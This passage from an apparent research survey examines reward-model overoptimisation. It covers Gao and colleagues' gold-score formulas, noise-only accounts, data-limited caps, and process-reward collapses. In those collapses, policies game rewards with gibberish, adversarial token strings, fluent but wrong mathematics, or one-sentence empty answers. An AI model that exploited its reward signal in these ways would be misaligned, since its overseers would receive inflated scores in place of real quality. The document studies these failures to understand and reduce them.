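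The random strings scored far below the reference answers and almost never beat them, so the reward model does not simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. In the second variant, the gibberish averaged −18.15 before any training, so the high scores came from the search, not from the text being meaningless. In the first variant, they also depended on the length of the text. Gibberish cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about +7, and the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30.

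The control does not show whether the high-scoring patterns predict anything in ordinary text. Gibberish might contain predictive features, since some brittle image patterns that look meaningless help classifiers recognise normal photographs. A fragment of code, for example, might score well because code tends to appear in good technical answers, and a long run of fragments could combine many such small signals. It is equally possible that the training comparisons never constrained the score of such an input.

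The researchers attacked each reward model separately and report no test of whether gibberish found against one raised the score of the other. The patterns they found differed between the two models, and also between the two variants on the same model. These differences don't rule out transfer, because a search keeps whichever pattern it finds first. The experiment also shows only that such inputs exist. A language model that starts from ordinary prose would incur a very large KL penalty for producing them.

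### A relabelling test for reward models

An exploit that transfers between reward models could reflect either a shared pattern or a shared accident. The relabelling test proposed earlier could distinguish the two, because it trains a fresh reward model only on optimised rejected answers marked as winners. Bukharin and colleagues used a similar design, but they marked their exploits as losers because they wanted to remove them.

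The result needs a control in which nobody optimises the rejected answers. A model trained on the unoptimised pairs would learn the reverse of raters' preferences, so if reward models normally reach 70% accuracy, it would score about 30%. An accuracy between 30% and 50% in the real test would be hard to interpret, because the exploits might carry a little true information, or they might be a meaningless mark so easy to learn that the model ignores everything else.

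Alternatively, the developer could toss a coin to decide which answer in each pair to optimise. The original quality of the answers would then be unrelated to the label, so 50% would be the right baseline. But this version could have the same leakage that Goh found in images.

Unlike the models in the image experiments, a fresh reward model starts from a pretrained language model that already represents much of what makes answers good, so a slight hint in the exploits might be enough to make it use that knowledge. To check, the developer could train another reward model on comparisons with randomly shuffled labels, find exploits against it, and repeat the test with those. A model trained on shuffled labels has learned nothing about raters, so its exploits should give an average accuracy of 50% over several runs. If they do better, pretraining is supplying the information. The fresh model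 should also start from a different pretrained model than the attacked one, so that the two don't share starting weights.

Gibberish is useful for testing whether the patterns that raise a reward model's score also predict human preferences in ordinary text, because it has no readable content that could reveal quality to the fresh model trained on it. Pairing gibberish with ordinary answers would teach the fresh model only that gibberish wins, which wouldn't help it compare two ordinary answers. The developer would instead need pairs of gibberish texts, one optimised for a high score and the other for a low one. If a model trained on these pairs scored above 50% on human comparisons, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are predictive in ordinary text. A failure would be weaker evidence that they are accidental, since the model might be unable to apply what it learned from gibberish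 to prose.

The test would also need many comparisons, because reward models have less room to score above chance than image classifiers do. The classifiers in the relabelling experiments could rise from 10% to 95% accuracy, but a reward model that does well on human preferences may reach only 70%, and guessing gives 50%. With 2,000 test comparisons, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so an accuracy of 54% would be clearly above chance, but 51% would not.

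The choice of exploits matters most. A fresh model would probably learn little from the exploits that Bukharin and colleagues found, because their search penalised patterns that a second reward model also rewarded. Exploits from ordinary reinforcement learning against a single reward model would make a fairer test, and developers are most likely to meet exploits of that kind.

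## Does true quality level off or fall as optimisation increases?

Transfer and relabelling tests give evidence about where exploits come from, but they don't measure how much harm they do as optimisation continues. The three accounts of Goodhart failure predict different curves. If an optimiser only selects for ordinary noise, true value keeps rising, but by less than the score. If it only raises a sign of quality without improving quality itself, true value stays flat. If it reaches answers where the score no longer tracks quality, true value falls.

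Whether true quality levels off or falls is still an imperfect guide to the cause. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536. They drew true values and errors independently, so nothing about how they were generated changed at high scores. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. When errors and true values both had heavy tails, the results matched their theorem that true value falls back towards its average. Padding a response can also lower its true value if the padding crowds out content.

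A proxy can give every answer the wrong score and do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true value. It still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n never lowers true value. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible outcomes depending on conditions: steady improvement, reward hacking, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

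### A gold model in place of human raters

Collecting enough human comparisons to measure a whole curve precisely is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and held back 10% of these comparisons for testing.

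They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty in others. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

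The pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge", the usual answer, highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold score is itself only a model's estimate of quality.

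### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain erodes.

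To find the peak for best-of-n, differentiate αd − βd² to get α − 2βd, and set this to zero. The peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. The table converts these distances into numbers of answers, using the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

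| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example the gold score is nearly flat between n = 100 and n = 60,000. Someone who stopped at 1,000 answers would see the curve level off and couldn't tell whether it was about to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, at least up to 10 nats.

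For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at d = 2.72 and returns to zero at d = 7.39. The formula can't be exact near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, but it predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse.

Larger reward models had lower values of β. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.1 doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak gold score. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More training comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the error almost as high as one pass did, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons clearly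 lowered it.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If a more capable model were better at finding exploits, it would probably peak earlier or show a wider gap. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

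### Why they link α to noise and β to breakdown

Regressional failure on its own predicts that true quality rises linearly with d. When scores are normally distributed, the expected best score out of n, in standard deviations, is between 1.28d and 1.35d for every n from 2 to 10,000. If the noise is also normal, expected true value is a fixed fraction of that score, so it follows a line with a lower slope and β would be about zero.

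Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores were roughly linear in d, but a straight line didn't fit them well enough to be useful for prediction. They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional failure. They attribute most of β to extremal failure, because optimisation moves answers away from those the reward model was trained on, and they interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness to unfamiliar answers.

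This interpretation leads to a prediction about collecting fresh feedback. Suppose that developers split the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

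Fresh feedback over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score and leaves the α term unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, two rounds raise the gold score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula also implies that k rounds multiply the highest attainable gold score by k, which can't hold indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, and they didn't test it with rounds of retraining.

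Dividing the distance d into rounds reduces any loss that grows faster than d, whether it comes from unfamiliar answers, heavy-tailed noise or padding that displaces content. So even if fresh feedback worked as predicted, this would not show that β measures extremal failure.

This attribution is Gao and colleagues' interpretation of one curve. They did not measure the kinds of failure separately, and they acknowledge that the fall could instead come from noise that violates the assumptions of their regressional formula. They also expect causal failure to look like regressional failure, so α can't separate the two. In their reinforcement-learning fits, α can stay the same for reward models of every size. If less noise raised α, α should be higher for larger reward models, which predict the gold labels better.

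The smoothness of the curve is also a little surprising for extremal failure, which *Embedded Agency* associates with a sharp change in behaviour. In the worked example, the β term already removes 20% of the gain at d = 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about six answers, and six answers rarely include anything far outside the ordinary range. But a reward model may break down at a different point for each prompt, and the average of many sharp drops can be a smooth curve. Measuring extremal failure directly would require checking how well proxy and gold scores agree on unusual answers, separately from ordinary ones.

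The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 design, so errors they have in common could hide some of the overoptimisation. The gold model may exaggerate the fall by scoring very unusual answers too low. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason the synthetic results might not carry over to real raters.

### Selecting answers compared with training on them

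Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart failure is whether it disappears under pure selection. Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which only selects among samples, can therefore show how much of the damage is causal. If reinforcement learning raised the proxy score mainly by padding answers, its gold score should be far below best-of-n's at the same proxy score.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked fairly similar. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, as we would expect if some of the failure were causal. Later it reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, which is hard to explain if causal failure was a large part of the problem. The clearest conclusion is that the fall in best-of-n's gold score can't be causal, because best-of-n never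 alters an answer.

The similarity doesn't show that the same mechanism operated in both methods. Reinforcement learning may have found quality improvements that are too rare for best-of-n to sample, and these could offset some padding. The team also found that a KL penalty increased the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

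### When noise alone predicts the curve

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the noise-only account more directly. They assumed normal, independent noise, as in the earlier regressional example. A reward model's accuracy p on pairs of answers then determines what fraction of any gain in its score is real. They solved for this fraction numerically, but it equals the square of the correlation sin(π(p − ½)) used earlier for answer length.

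The square root of this fraction gives the true value that best-of-n achieves, compared with selecting on the gold score itself.

| Accuracy on pairs | Fraction of the score gain that is real | True value achieved, relative to selecting on the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The fractions are the same at every n, so on this account even a reward model with 60% accuracy never makes answers worse, although it overstates the improvement tenfold.

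To test this, the team trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a language model against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning on 2,733 prompts.

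When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, its scores hardly fell as best-of-n moved further from the starting model, which fits the noise-only account. When the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels reversed, its scores fell noticeably for nearly all proxies. Wen, Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to other kinds of Goodhart failure in the second set-up. Pairs with similar accuracy could behave quite differently, and several did not follow the predicted relation between accuracy and the real fraction.

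The two set-ups used different reward models as the gold model but drew their proxies from the same group of ten. A gold model trained with some labels reversed may have odd preferences that other reward models don't share, so optimising against any of those other models could lower the gold score. A fall in the gold score can therefore reflect the choice of gold model as well as the proxy.

The study offers one clue about where the errors are. With best-of-n, the best predictor of a proxy's success was its accuracy on pairs whose better answer ranked in the middle and whose worse answer ranked lower. With reinforcement learning, the best predictor was its accuracy on pairs whose better answer ranked near the top. This suggests that reinforcement learning depends more on how a reward model scores very good answers, and an ordinary test set may contain few of them.

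### More data and more accurate judges

Besides noise and breakdown, limited preference data can put a ceiling on quality, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and ask how much any method could gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K.

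The KL limit alone caps the gain at σ√(2K), which explains why Gao's curves start out roughly proportional to the square root of KL. The data impose a separate cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a developer knows nothing about the others in this model, so the best possible strategy is to pick the best of the answers that were compared. With p as the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the two caps together are

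$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the maximum gain is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

In this theoretical model, true value levels off but need not fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. The average score of the chosen answers then equals their average true value, so optimising harder never lowers that true value. A fall in practice therefore implies that the reward model is not an ideal proxy. Its scores may be overconfident for answers unlike those in its training data, or may not be properly discounted for noise.

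The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers for each test prompt. The highest gold score reached with best-of-n grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the dataset size. For the smallest proxy, this formula fit only slightly better than log M itself, explaining 99.2% of the variance across dataset sizes compared with 99.0%. Its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. These fits describe the height of the peak, not the fall after it, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and the training of language models to future work.

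More accurate judges don't always produce better language models either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that read two stories and pick the better one instead of scoring each. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, used those judges to train language models to write stories, and rated the results with the gold judge on an Elo scale.

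One of the smaller judges had 4 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Training raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. A language model trained on the trained judge's verdicts peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The same language model trained on the untrained judge's verdicts had a rating of 542 at that step. On the usual Elo scale, a fall from 803 to 501 means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

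Judges that answered without writing out their reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but they usually led to better language models. The highest rating with a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind was 961. Because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, the experiment can't show that writing out the reasoning caused the problem. A follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

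### Human raters and answers that a program can check

Results from a learned gold model don't show whether people would see the same decline. Stiennon and colleagues had already tested this on summaries by optimising against an early version of their reward model to different degrees and asking labellers to judge the results. At first labellers preferred the optimised summaries, but with stronger optimisation their preferences fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse. So the rise and fall is not an artefact of learned gold models, although the experiment doesn't show whether padding, unfamiliar text or something else caused it.

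Tasks with checkable answers give a firmer measure of true quality than a learned gold model does. For example, many developers train language models for mathematics with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. A program can check whether the final answer is right.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using a process reward model's score as the reward. They ran the experiment with two process reward models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen series. Both give scores between 0 and 1.

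| Process reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy on the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The exam has 30 problems a year, so 3–4% is about one problem. The language model was weak from the start, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. The experiment therefore shows that quality didn't rise, but not whether it stayed flat or fell.

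To measure how much of the reward gain with Skywork came from style, the researchers had the trained language model's solutions to the 2025 exam reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rewording alone probably does not explain the drop, because in a separate test it changed a larger Skywork reward model's scores for ordinary solutions by only −0.02 on average. However, the researchers did not run the control of rewording the solutions from before training and scoring them with the same small reward model.

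The style part looks like causal failure if fluent mathematical writing tends to accompany correct reasoning in the training data, because the language model produced the fluency without the reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% of the gain the content component, but this content was not necessarily correct, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. Longer or more elaborate reasoning could remain after rewording and still be wrong.

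They also searched for short strings of tokens that raised Skywork's scores when added to flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight solutions, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from the following year. These strings typically consisted of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". Such words may well be more common in correct solutions, which would make them a brittle but predictive pattern, though they did not test this. The same search barely changed the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and lowered those of the Qwen model.

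The language model trained against Qwen failed differently. It came to answer every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model is meant to identify the first wrong step, and the overall reward is the score of the weakest step. An answer with no mathematical claims has no wrong step, so the reward model may have scored it correctly by its own standard. The absence of errors works as a proxy for solving the problem in ordinary solutions, which all make claims, but fails for empty ones. This is closest to extremal failure, and it appeared within 100 training steps.

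Other studies of process rewards have found similar collapses:

- *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a process reward model on 10,000 recorded attempts at a task, then trained an agent against it. The process reward kept rising, while the rate of actual success peaked and then declined. The paper suggests that the agent may have drifted too far from the recorded attempts, or that there were too few of them.
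- *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up the rewards of all the steps encourages a language model to write more thinking steps and fewer steps that solve the problem. With another way of assigning rewards, the model learned to give irrelevant answers such as "Happy Birthday." or no answer at all. The paper's remedy was to add a reward for verifiably correct answers. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, training still collapsed at step 365, with a sharp drop in accuracy.

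Best-of-n has a better record than reinforcement learning. In Gui and colleagues' tests with checkable answers, it rarely did worse than a random choice. Reinforcement learning may do worse because it allows causal failure, or because it moves further from the starting model. The published comparisons don't separate these explanations, because the studies used different tasks and reward models.

One experiment separates the effect of a reward model's training labels from that of its training method. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a language model trained against a conventional, supervised process reward model collapsed around iteration 30, when its answers shrank to almost nothing and the KL divergence jumped. With a process reward model that had learned without step-by-step labels, the failure came much later and the language model stayed closer to its starting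 point. The researchers then kept the supervised training method but used the labelling pattern that the unsupervised model had learned, and the trivial exploits disappeared. This suggests that the collapse came from patterns in the original labels rather than from the training method.
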